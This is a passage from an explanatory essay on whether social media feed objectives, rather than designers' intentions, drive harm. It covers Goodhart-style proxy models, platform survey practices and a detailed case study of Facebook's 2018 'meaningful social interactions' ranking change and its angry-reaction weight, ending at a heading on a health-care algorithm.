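Outside audits don't depend on the company's honesty. Researchers compare what a feed shows people with what they would otherwise see, or with what they say they want. But an audit measures only the feed's output, so researchers have to infer the objective. MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that in July 2026 X fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts people did not follow. Anyone auditing the feed before the fix might have taken those posts for a deliberate policy.

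Cunningham and colleagues also describe a possible selection bias. If a feed shows only posts whose combined scores for engagement and quality exceed a threshold, a poor post must be very engaging to get in, while a good post need not be. Researchers who studied only the posts in the feed would then find that engaging posts tend to be poor, even if no such link existed among all posts. Platform staff at the workshop nevertheless believed the link was real and large in many cases, especially for posts about politics and health.

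Audits can also go out of date. After one study of X, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but said this was "no longer true", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. The August weights are not enough to show whether Bier is right, because a reply counted ten times as much as a like but replies are rarer.

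Statements like Bier's need to be specific before anyone can check them. In Lawfare, a group that included Instagram policy staff objected that focusing on engagement misses the complexity of these systems, which also use survey answers and other signals. The group is right that these other signals exist, but nobody can tell whether the signals matter without knowing their weights. For example, X's August formula includes a term for whether a user lingers on a post, but the term's weight is zero.

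In October, Musk said X was developing models to better predict how long people view posts and whether they finish reading them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). The effect on the feed depends on how much weight the ranking gives these predictions. In August, each second of predicted viewing added 0.004 to a post's score, so 25 seconds added as much as a 20% chance of a like. In 2023, Narayanan was glad that Twitter seemed not to use viewing time at all, because people can't help looking at some posts they would never choose to share.

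An executive's statement is more believable when it is awkward for the company. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Cunningham and colleagues cite this as evidence that engagement and quality can conflict.

### What platform staff say they optimise

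Most platforms lower the rank of some posts that people click on, according to platform staff at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop. A platform that simply maximised clicks would have no reason to do this. The staff described long-term retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, as a central goal.

They agreed that ranking by predicted engagement raises retention, but some kinds of engagement are more informative than others. Time spent on an item is more informative than whether a user saw it, and a long comment is more informative than a short one. YouTube, for example, ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which led to misleading and sexualised thumbnails. It then switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

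Most of the platforms also gave substantial weight to quality scores, which may come from paid raters or from programs trained on their judgements. Participants generally believed that many of these scores improve retention. Platforms can also rank political posts differently from other posts. Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts in 2021, and two other platforms at the workshop said they had special rules for politics and health. A feed can therefore be optimised for different things depending on the subject.

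Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys about single items, such as whether a post was worth the user's time. Few users answer, so the platforms train models to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. The wording also matters a lot. Workshop participants found it hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. To spread the answers out, YouTube once offered options ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

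Platforms may also choose a survey question because they expect it to produce the answers they want. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey justified a decision Facebook already wanted to make, and was not an independent check on what users want.

These accounts come from people with a stake in how platforms are seen, and several of the paper's authors worked for LinkedIn or Pinterest. But much of the paper rests on leaked documents and published experiments, and it identifies claims that lack such support. For example, several platforms reported that using predicted survey answers improved retention, but its authors knew of no clear public evidence for this.

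These platforms therefore don't simply maximise clicks, but they don't necessarily maximise what is good for users either. Someone may return to an app every day for years and wish they didn't. Platforms also cannot easily work out which weights would maximise retention, because that would take many large, long experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to do it. Even a company that sincerely wants people to be glad they came back has to guess many of its weights.

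### Profit and market dominance

Critics often describe the commercial aim simply as profit. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), Aza Raskin called this one of the pet peeves he shares with his podcast co-host, Tristan Harris. Raskin argued that if AI companies cared only about profit, the threat of copyright lawsuits and of liability for harm to children would deter them. He said they carry on because they are competing to dominate a market they expect to be enormous.

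Harris said the same had been true of social media, where companies wanted more users, younger users and a larger share of the world's attention. He described a loop in which an AI company launches an impressive model, attracts users, and cites their number to raise money from investors. It spends the money on engineers and computer chips, and uses these and the records of its users' activity to train the next model. When a listener asked why companies give expensive AI tools to children, who have no money, Raskin answered that people who start using a product when young tend to stay with it.

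But a patient company that wanted only profit might do all of this too. Harris conceded this when he said the path eventually leads to "some dollars". He and Raskin have shown that this year's profit is a poor predictor of what companies will do, but not that the companies ultimately want something other than profit.

"Dominance" is also hard to test as an explanation, because almost any costly decision can look like a bid for it. The claim becomes testable once someone names the quantity the company is trying to increase, such as daily users or share of the time people spend online. A company that competes for users should keep a loss-making service running while the service's audience grows. If it closed such a service to save money, profit would be the better explanation.

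## Predicting when the objective and the intended benefit diverge

You can know that a feed's engineers rank posts by predicted comments, and that its managers keep any change that raises daily use, and still not know whether users will be better or worse off. Most organisations use proxies to guide their decisions, and many get good results. A baker who watches only her sales will probably end up baking better bread. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to work out when raising a proxy improves what people care about and when it worsens it.

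### Three early warnings

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart told a conference called by the Reserve Bank of Australia that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". He was discussing monetary targeting and, according to Radix's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, considered it a throwaway remark. Suppose prices have usually risen after a certain measure of the money supply rose. A central bank that wants steady prices may try to hold that measure down. But banks can respond by offering accounts that the measure doesn't include, and the link between the measure and prices breaks. Goodhart's law is now best known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

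Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. In an experiment he cited, schools in Texarkana hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid the contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. Campbell thought test scores could be a good guide to what children had learned, as long as their teachers were aiming at general competence.

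Steven Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, first published in 1975, observed that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Universities, for example, hope professors will teach well but promote them mainly for research. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that such arrangements are often sensible because organisations have to serve contradictory goals. A university might reward research and rely on professional pride to motivate good teaching. A feed's managers could make the same defence, but only if something other than the reward protects users.

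A small model helps with two things a manager can't tell from these warnings: how much harm to expect, and whether a poor proxy is still better than none.

### Engagement as value plus noise

Suppose the photo feed's posts differ in their value to readers. The average post scores 0, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1, so about two-thirds of posts score between −1 and 1. Engagement also depends on noise, meaning anything unrelated to value that attracts clicks, such as a bright colour or a famous face:

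engagement = value + noise

The feed shows the 10% of posts with the most engagement. Without noise, these are also the most valuable 10%, with an average value of 1.75. If value and noise are independent and follow bell curves, the average value of the posts shown is 1.75 ÷ √(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the noise.

| Standard deviation of noise | Average engagement of posts shown | Average value of posts shown |
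|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 3.92 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 5.55 | 0.55 |

Readers do better in every row than with randomly picked posts, which average 0, so an imperfect proxy is still useful here, though less so as the noise grows. But engagement rises down the table while value falls. If each row were a different kind of content and the managers looked only at engagement, they would choose the kind that benefits readers least. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) points out that no measure avoids this loss completely, because selecting for an inexact measure always selects for its errors too.

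The gain can turn into a loss if harmful posts are themselves engaging. Suppose posts also differ in how provocative they are, again with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each unit of provocation does one unit of harm, to the reader or to somebody else, and adds *a* units of engagement:

benefit = value − provocation

engagement = value + *a* × provocation + noise

If value, provocation and noise are all independent of one another and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the top tenth of posts has an average benefit of 1.75 × (1 − *a*) ÷ √(2 + *a*²).

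| Engagement added by each unit of provocation (*a*) | Average benefit of posts shown |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.72 |

In the last row, people would be better off with a random feed. Selecting posts more strictly makes this worse, with the top 1% averaging a benefit of −1.09. Ranking by engagement helps if engagement and benefit tend to rise together across the available posts, and does harm if one tends to fall as the other rises.

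Zuckerberg has admitted that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, which suggests that *a* is above zero for many harmful posts. The Integrity Institute's *Social Media and the Spread of Harmful Content* calls this unsurprising and compares it to drivers slowing down to look at an accident. But neither source shows that *a* is large enough to cancel the value of everything else in the feed.

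Whether the objective and the intended benefit diverge also depends on the kind of harm and on which metric the company optimises. Clickbait can reduce retention, as YouTube found with misleading thumbnails, so the company has a selfish reason to demote it. But according to Cunningham, nudity, hate speech and partisan posts often attract clicks and also keep people coming back, and platforms that asked users about such posts were often disappointed that users quite liked them. Switching from clicks to retention should therefore reduce clickbait but could leave the amount of hate speech unchanged.

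Bell curves also make extreme noise very rare, but on a real feed a few posts attract enormous attention for reasons unrelated to their value. If one post in a hundred sets off a pile-on that adds 10 to its engagement, then in the model without provocation and with a noise level of 1, the top tenth of posts has an average value of 1.15, only slightly less than before. The top 2% averages 0.94, and the top 1% consists almost entirely of pile-ons and averages 0. A company that shows only its most engaging 1% would therefore serve readers worse than one that shows the top 10%.

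In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that whether pushing a measure further is merely useless or does harm depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values. They assumed that the gap and the goal were independent. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption and still found a case in which optimising too far did harm.

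The link between engagement and value can also change because the company exploits it, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe several ways this happens. Very high engagement may have a different cause from moderate engagement. Someone who watches videos for twenty minutes is probably interested, but someone who watches for nine hours may be unable to sleep. The company may also try to raise the measure directly, for example by nagging everyone to comment after noticing that contented users comment more. Other people may exploit the measure too, such as those who run a page and ask its followers to comment "yes" if they love their mothers.

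### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if designers try an obvious remedy, adding more measures to the formula, but still leave something out. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A machine pursues an objective that includes only some of the attributes.

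They illustrate this with a feed whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, so the squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. They leave out well-being, which is extremely hard to measure, and diversity, which is about as costly to measure as engagement quality. Suppose the feed starts out chronological, with high diversity and well-being:

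| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, but the total benefit rises at first and then falls below its starting point. Anyone who judged the new ranking at the midway stage would be right to call it a success so far.

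The loss in this example stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no more room for the other two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be unlimited under two conditions. First, going far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than any chosen level, which tends to be true when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to get bad enough. Any fixed, incomplete objective then eventually leaves people worse off than any chosen level, whichever attributes it includes and however the machine pursues it.

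The proof also applies only if the machine pursues the same objective forever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the loss by regularly replacing the objective with one based on whatever they currently care about most. This works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. In the table, revenue and engagement quality are the right targets until the midway stage. After that, somebody has to notice that well-being is falling and care enough to change the objective. The theorem therefore supports the strong claim, that intentions stop mattering once an objective is in place, only where nobody ever revises the objective.

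An objective can also go wrong by rewarding a step towards a goal as if it were part of the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a program earns a large reward for reaching a goal but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the objective adds even a small reward for the step before the goal, the program scores best by staying at that step. Similarly, opening the photo feed is a step towards hearing from friends, but a team with a target for daily visits can meet it by bringing people back for any reason.

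### When people choose what they don't want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that designing a feed to give users whatever they choose can fail to avoid these problems, even if the company cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. An empty salad bowl would have been better evidence that the guest wanted more. The host's mistake is to rely on revealed preference, the assumption that people want whatever they choose.

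In their model, a user has a reflective self, whose preferences count as the user's real ones, and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. It gets an average value of *v* from each item while it is still interested, and gives up *W*, the value of doing something else for that time. After each item there is a chance *q* that it wants more. There is also a chance *p* that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and his co-authors call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The averages for a session are:

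items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The last term in each formula covers the time after the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self continues. If welfare would be negative, the user never opens the app. With *v* = 3 and *W* = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
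| Holds interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Still more moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A company that measures only session length can't tell the second row from the third, although users are three times better off in the second. If it keeps making the content more moreish, engagement climbs until users suddenly quit. When only moreishness changes, engagement peaks exactly where the user's welfare reaches zero. Falling retention would be a late warning in this model, because users keep coming back as long as a visit is worth anything to them.

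How closely engagement tracks users' welfare depends on the content available. If more moreish posts are also better, engagement and welfare rise together for a while before they diverge. If nothing is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare. Engagement can be a poor measure of welfare even when users don't act on impulse, for example if a platform favours a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

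In this model, a kind company and a greedy one will choose the same content if both rely on session length, which is good support for the view that the objective matters more than the designers' intentions. But Kleinberg and colleagues suggest how a company could learn more, such as by surveying users after sessions to see whether longer ones leave them more or less satisfied. A company that cares about its users has a reason to do this even if it won't raise revenue, so intentions could still make a difference by changing what the company measures.

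The model leaves out harm to anyone except the user. It also assumes that people know roughly what a visit is worth and can skip it if it isn't worthwhile, so their welfare never falls below zero. It could fall below zero for a user who underestimates how long they will stay.

### The invisible hand

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith made the best-known case that pursuing profit can benefit others. A baker who wants only to earn a living still supplies good bread, because otherwise customers would go elsewhere. Today's critics of social media agree with Smith that good intentions don't produce the outcome, but they describe a case where the pursuit of profit does harm.

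Economists have since worked out when this argument holds. Buyers must know what they are getting, sellers must compete for them, and the trade must not harm anyone else. Services funded by advertising only partly meet these conditions.

The buyers are advertisers, who can judge fairly well what they get for their money. According to an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, some platforms charge by the number of users who see an advertisement, while X and Facebook more often charge for actions such as clicks or purchases. This may shape a company's priorities, since it may gain more from long sessions in the first case and from frequent clicking in the second. Users give their time rather than money. They know from experience whether they enjoy an app, which gives the company some reason to please them, but they never see the posts a different ranking would have shown them. If Kleinberg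 and colleagues are right, users also don't make a considered choice to view much of what they see.

Competition is weaker among social networks than among bakers, because people who leave a network also leave their friends behind. New apps do win users from old ones, but they can do it with content that leaves people wanting more as well as with good content.

The condition about harm to others fails most clearly. A taunt aimed at cyclists may satisfy the user who enjoys it, but it harms the cyclists. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (Lee and Sundaram, 2026) proposes an economist's usual remedy of making the harmful product more expensive. Users bid for places in their followers' feeds, and a tax leaves those who post misinformation or abuse with less to spend. In simulations on a real network, the posters' own welfare was on average 36.3% higher than under other ways of building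 a feed. Identifying harmful posts is a large part of the problem, however, and the scheme assumes that a platform can already do it.

Smith's conditions nearly hold when someone looks for a video on how to mend a dripping tap. The viewer knows what they want, will soon see whether the repair worked, and can easily switch to another website, and nobody else is affected. The conditions are much further from holding for political quarrels. The same objective on the same platform could therefore do good with one kind of content and harm with another. Companies that rank political content by special rules seem to have reached a similar view.

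### Rankings that respond to their readers

In the models so far, one reader's behaviour does not affect what the next reader sees. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in October 2025) models a ranking in which it does. Each click adds a point to an article's popularity, and popular articles move up the list. The designers can add a bonus for likes and shares. They can also personalise the list, so that clicks from readers on one political side count less, or not at all, towards the ranking shown to readers on the other.

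The researchers first measured how people behave when the ranking does not respond to them. In May and June 2025 they recruited 432 US residents and gave each four tasks, on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. In each task, participants stated their own position and saw ten articles about the same event in random order. Two articles came from each of five positions between extreme left and extreme right. Participants clicked on one article and then said whether they would like it, share it, do both or do neither.

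People were about 9% more likely to click on an article for each place it moved up the list, and they preferred articles from their own side. Those on the extreme left liked or shared about 50% of the articles they clicked on, and those on the extreme right about 47%, compared with 30–40% for everyone else. A bonus for likes and shares therefore gives people with the most extreme views extra influence.

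A second experiment, with 1,534 participants, let the rankings change as people used them. The researchers compared a single list ranked only by clicks with separate lists for left, centre and right, in which a like or share counted for as much as 100 further clicks. They ran each version three times per topic, with about 253 choices per run.

Readers on the left and right clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often under the personalised version, and on centrist articles 15–20% less often. Centrist readers' clicks did not change significantly. Centrist articles had an average rank of 2.4 on the shared list, but fell to 3.9 on the left's list and 5.5 on the right's. The articles people chose became more extreme on all four topics, though not significantly on climate change. The gap between what left and right readers chose widened on every topic except gender policies.

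This is limited support for the causal claim about objectives, since nobody in the experiment set out to make readers choose more extreme news. But the researchers changed the bonus and the personalisation together, so the experiment doesn't establish that rewarding engagement alone caused the result. In their simulations, personalisation had the larger effect. They also did only three runs per topic and version, too few for a significance test that treats each run as a single observation. The differences remained significant when they grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50.

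D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people clicked on, not whether their opinions changed or whether they came to dislike the other side. Participants had to choose a news article on a divisive topic, whereas many people open a feed for something else. The model also implies a weaker effect on topics where people with extreme views are no more active than anyone else.

### How hard real systems optimise

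Many of these results depend on a company pushing its objective very hard, and real companies may not. A researcher noted in testimony published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021) that established platforms typically aim at more than short-run engagement. Cunningham adds that advertisers, app stores, regulators and a platform's own employees object to harmful posts, which limits how hard its managers can push that objective. Poor predictions of what each user will do limit them further.

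Optimising less hard helps with some of the problems. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a proxy is less likely to break down in typical situations than at the extremes reached by hard optimisation, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals to limit optimisation deliberately for this reason. In the four-attribute example, a company that stopped midway would have done only good. Researchers interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *ranking content on signals other than user engagement* say that real platforms may not have reached the point where every social gain requires them to give something up.

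Weak optimisation does not prevent harm when harmful posts are more engaging. In the model where each unit of provocation adds two units of engagement, the most engaging tenth of posts had an average benefit of −0.72. If a company only dropped the less engaging half of its posts, the average would still be −0.33.

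## Comparing intention, objective and outcome in documented cases

The models in the previous section show how raising a proxy can hurt the people a product is supposed to help. Checking whether this happens in practice requires cases with a record of what the designers wanted, what the system optimised and what followed. Facebook's 2018 ranking change has the fullest record, because the documents Frances Haugen leaked include much of the company's internal discussion of it. The records are shorter for a health-care algorithm, a job advertisement and YouTube's recommendations.

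### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would show people more posts from friends, family and groups, and fewer from businesses and media. In the Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that he wanted to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. He cited research suggesting that passively watching video was worse for people than interacting with each other, and he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, described the aim as "connecting with people" rather than "consuming media in isolation" in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (Mosseri, 2018).

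Staff may have been sincerely concerned about well-being, but they also had a business reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and users had been writing fewer original posts for years. Some staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. In an internal training video, one employee gave both motives, saying that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

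The new objective was a metric called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Staff chose its weights in just over a month, according to Metz's CNN report on the leaked documents, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments, in which some posts got extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. These experiments measured how well each kind of feedback kept people posting, which may differ from its effect on their well-being.

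| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 according to Metz; 5, or 30 for a "significant" RSVP, according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as "significant" if it had about five or more different words. It then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the people interacting shared only a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

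Suppose a photograph of a new baby gets 40 likes, 5 "love" reactions and 3 long comments, all from friends. It earns 40 + 25 + 90 = 155 points. A quarrel about immigration gets 5 likes, 10 "angry" reactions and 12 long comments, and earns 415 points before the multiplier. If the people quarrelling are strangers, the total falls to 125, below the photograph's score. If they belong to the same group, it falls to 208, which is still above it. The multiplier favoured people who knew each other, but long comments earned the same number of points whether they were insults or congratulations.

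The weights also differed from what users had told Facebook. Many surveyed users placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet Facebook gave a reshare with a few words added the same weight as a substantial comment.

### What followed the 2018 change

The change helped the business at first. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly rose. A 2019 research note that Metz describes also recorded gains in revenue and in time spent looking at the News Feed. Both findings about time spent can be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook.

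By April 2018, Facebook staff had found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September they had chosen a mixture of MSI and recommended video for 11 countries. Zuckerberg had justified the introduction of MSI partly by the harm of passive video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer an effective way to increase the number of visits. These decisions suggest that managers treated MSI as a way to increase daily use and relied on it less where it stopped working.

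The results for users were mixed. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to people than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many thought their feeds had got worse.

Publishers had known from the start what the new ranking would reward. Nieman Lab's *Facebook drastically changes News Feed to make it “good for people”* (2018) quotes Mosseri's warning that pages would lose most if people did not react to their posts or comment on them. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. A BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. He said his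 staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Peretti had a grievance, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher then checked BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and found that links with more negative comments got more clicks. This could mean that anger attracts readers, or just that widely read articles attract more critics.

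Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

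Brad Parscale, who ran digital strategy for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, suspected that talk of a "healthy" feed was cover for suppressing conservatives. If Facebook intended this, it may have failed. In *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) say the new ranking may have doubled shares of local Republican parties' posts relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, although the Democratic parties posted more often. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, they found it difficult to be sure of the cause.

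Other outside data fit the complaints. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) reports that the tracking company NewsWhip found engagement was 50% higher in early 2019 than in 2018. "Angry" was the most common reaction to political posts, though such posts might have done well even without the change.

In *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, the economist Callum Shaw used Facebook's records of how often Americans of different political leanings saw and shared articles from 35 news outlets between 2017 and early 2019. When Facebook changed its ranking, engagement with less reliable outlets jumped relative to more reliable ones. Shaw also estimated how much more closely the new ranking connected like-minded people. For every 1% rise in this measure, users' tendency to favour news from their own side rose by 0.46%, even after allowing for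 which articles they saw.

Shaw had to allow for another update made at the same time, which favoured news sources that users said they trusted. That update should have helped reliable outlets, so it is unlikely to explain the gains of unreliable ones.

Facebook's researchers put most of the blame on the weight given to reshares. Shaw's explanation is that people share dubious stories more freely when the friends who will see them are likely to agree. If so, some of the damage came from the multiplier for close connections, the part of the formula nearest to Zuckerberg's stated aim. A metric that followed "friends first" more closely might then have made the news on Facebook worse.

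Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, studied posts from the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. They estimate that the political share of posts was 15.5% higher in the first year after the change than it would otherwise have been, and 22.1% higher by the fourth, although the number of political posts hardly changed. They infer that Facebook filtered out non-political posts. But they counted everything the pages published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone, so it is more likely that non-political pages published less.

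Intentions did not stay quite the same in the 2018 change, because Zuckerberg gave product managers a new goal as well as a new metric. But the new goal was, if anything, kinder than the old one of helping people find relevant content. The complaints arose despite these good intentions, and news sharing began to change when the ranking did. This is fairly strong evidence that the objective affected what people published and shared, but much weaker evidence about whether Facebook's users became more hostile to each other.

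### The fixes Zuckerberg resisted

Facebook's staff soon proposed changes to the formula. One was to weaken "downstream MSI", a part that ranked a post higher if people were likely to comment on it or reshare it further down a chain of reshares. Early tests on political and health posts showed that this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

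Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Zuckerberg had introduced the MSI metric to improve users' well-being, and he now gave a possible fall in it as a reason not to extend a change meant to protect them.

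### Cutting the angry reaction to zero

In 2017 Facebook made all five new emoji reactions, "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry", worth five likes each, reasoning that choosing an emoji takes more effort than a like and so shows a stronger response. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Washington Post's coverage for leaving many readers with the false impression that Facebook had singled out anger for a reward.

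Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces a message in which a staff member asked at the time whether this would fill the feed with controversial posts. The Post's article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

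Angry reactions were rare, at 429 million a week compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "loves". Even at five points each, they would have made up less than 2% of the points from these three reactions. The weight therefore had little effect on an ordinary post, but it could greatly affect one that attracted much more anger than usual.

Facebook also had a rule that halved the scores of posts it judged harmful. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, so a harmful post with a score that high stayed at the top of the feed even after the cut. A member of staff later wrote that "the voice of caution won out" when managers turned down proposals in 2019 to lower the weight of the angry reaction.

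In 2020 Facebook cut the ranking weight of all emoji reactions to 1.5. In September it cut the weight of "angry" to zero, after further research showed that users disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Public relations also played a part, since staff had discussed with the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

Facebook's data scientists found that after the company changed the weight of the "angry" reaction, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. This comes close to the comparison needed to test the causal claim, because the same company, under the same chief executive, changed a weight and got a different feed. But Merrill and Oremus don't give the size of these reductions. Facebook also raised the weights of "love" and "sad" to 2 and stopped counting single-character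 comments at about the same time, so the change to the "angry" weight may not explain the whole effect. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found patterns in news engagement that fit the 2018 change well but are hard to explain by the lower weights of 2020.

The steady level of activity suggests that profit does not explain everything Facebook did. If the documents are accurate, the company kept a harmful weight for three years, and by the end it did nothing for engagement. Managers might have found this out sooner if they had agreed to try the change.

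### What leaked documents can prove

Frances Haugen's documents are good evidence of the weights, who warned about them and when, and some of the decisions that followed. They show that people at Facebook knew about the problem with angry reactions at least a year before the company fixed it.

The Facebook Papers are weaker evidence of what the company as a whole believed. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former employee says that most of them are posts and comment threads, often by people who had no part in the decision being discussed and knew little about it. Names and job titles are blacked out, so it is hard to tell which writers were experts. Stepanov's memo deserves more trust than a passing comment because she was reporting a meeting with the man who made the decision, but it is still only her account.

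The published record also has gaps. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin call it fragmented in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. They left out two parts of a series of notes explaining MSI because those parts contained sensitive information about the company.

An internal document that reports an effect on society also doesn't prove that the effect occurred. The report on Polish parties shows that a party blamed the algorithm, but a party that has become more hostile has an obvious reason to blame someone else. A better test would compare the party's Facebook posts with its leaflets and speeches over the same period. In Spain, one research firm found that insults and threats on public political pages rose 43% over 15 months, but that period began during the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before Facebook changed its ranking.

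Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", which had been growing for decades. This is true, but the researchers had said only that the change made an existing problem worse.

Facebook's feed no longer works as it did in 2018. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analysed nearly 7.9 billion reactions to posts by 40 American news organisations and concluded that Facebook made news much less visible in those years. Facebook ended that policy in January 2025. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that since October 2026 users have been able to add or remove interests by typing a request to a chatbot. X has meanwhile repeated part of what Facebook tried in 2018. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately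 impacts Democrats* quotes X as saying it introduced its reply bonus for friends because angry replies were spreading provocative posts.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

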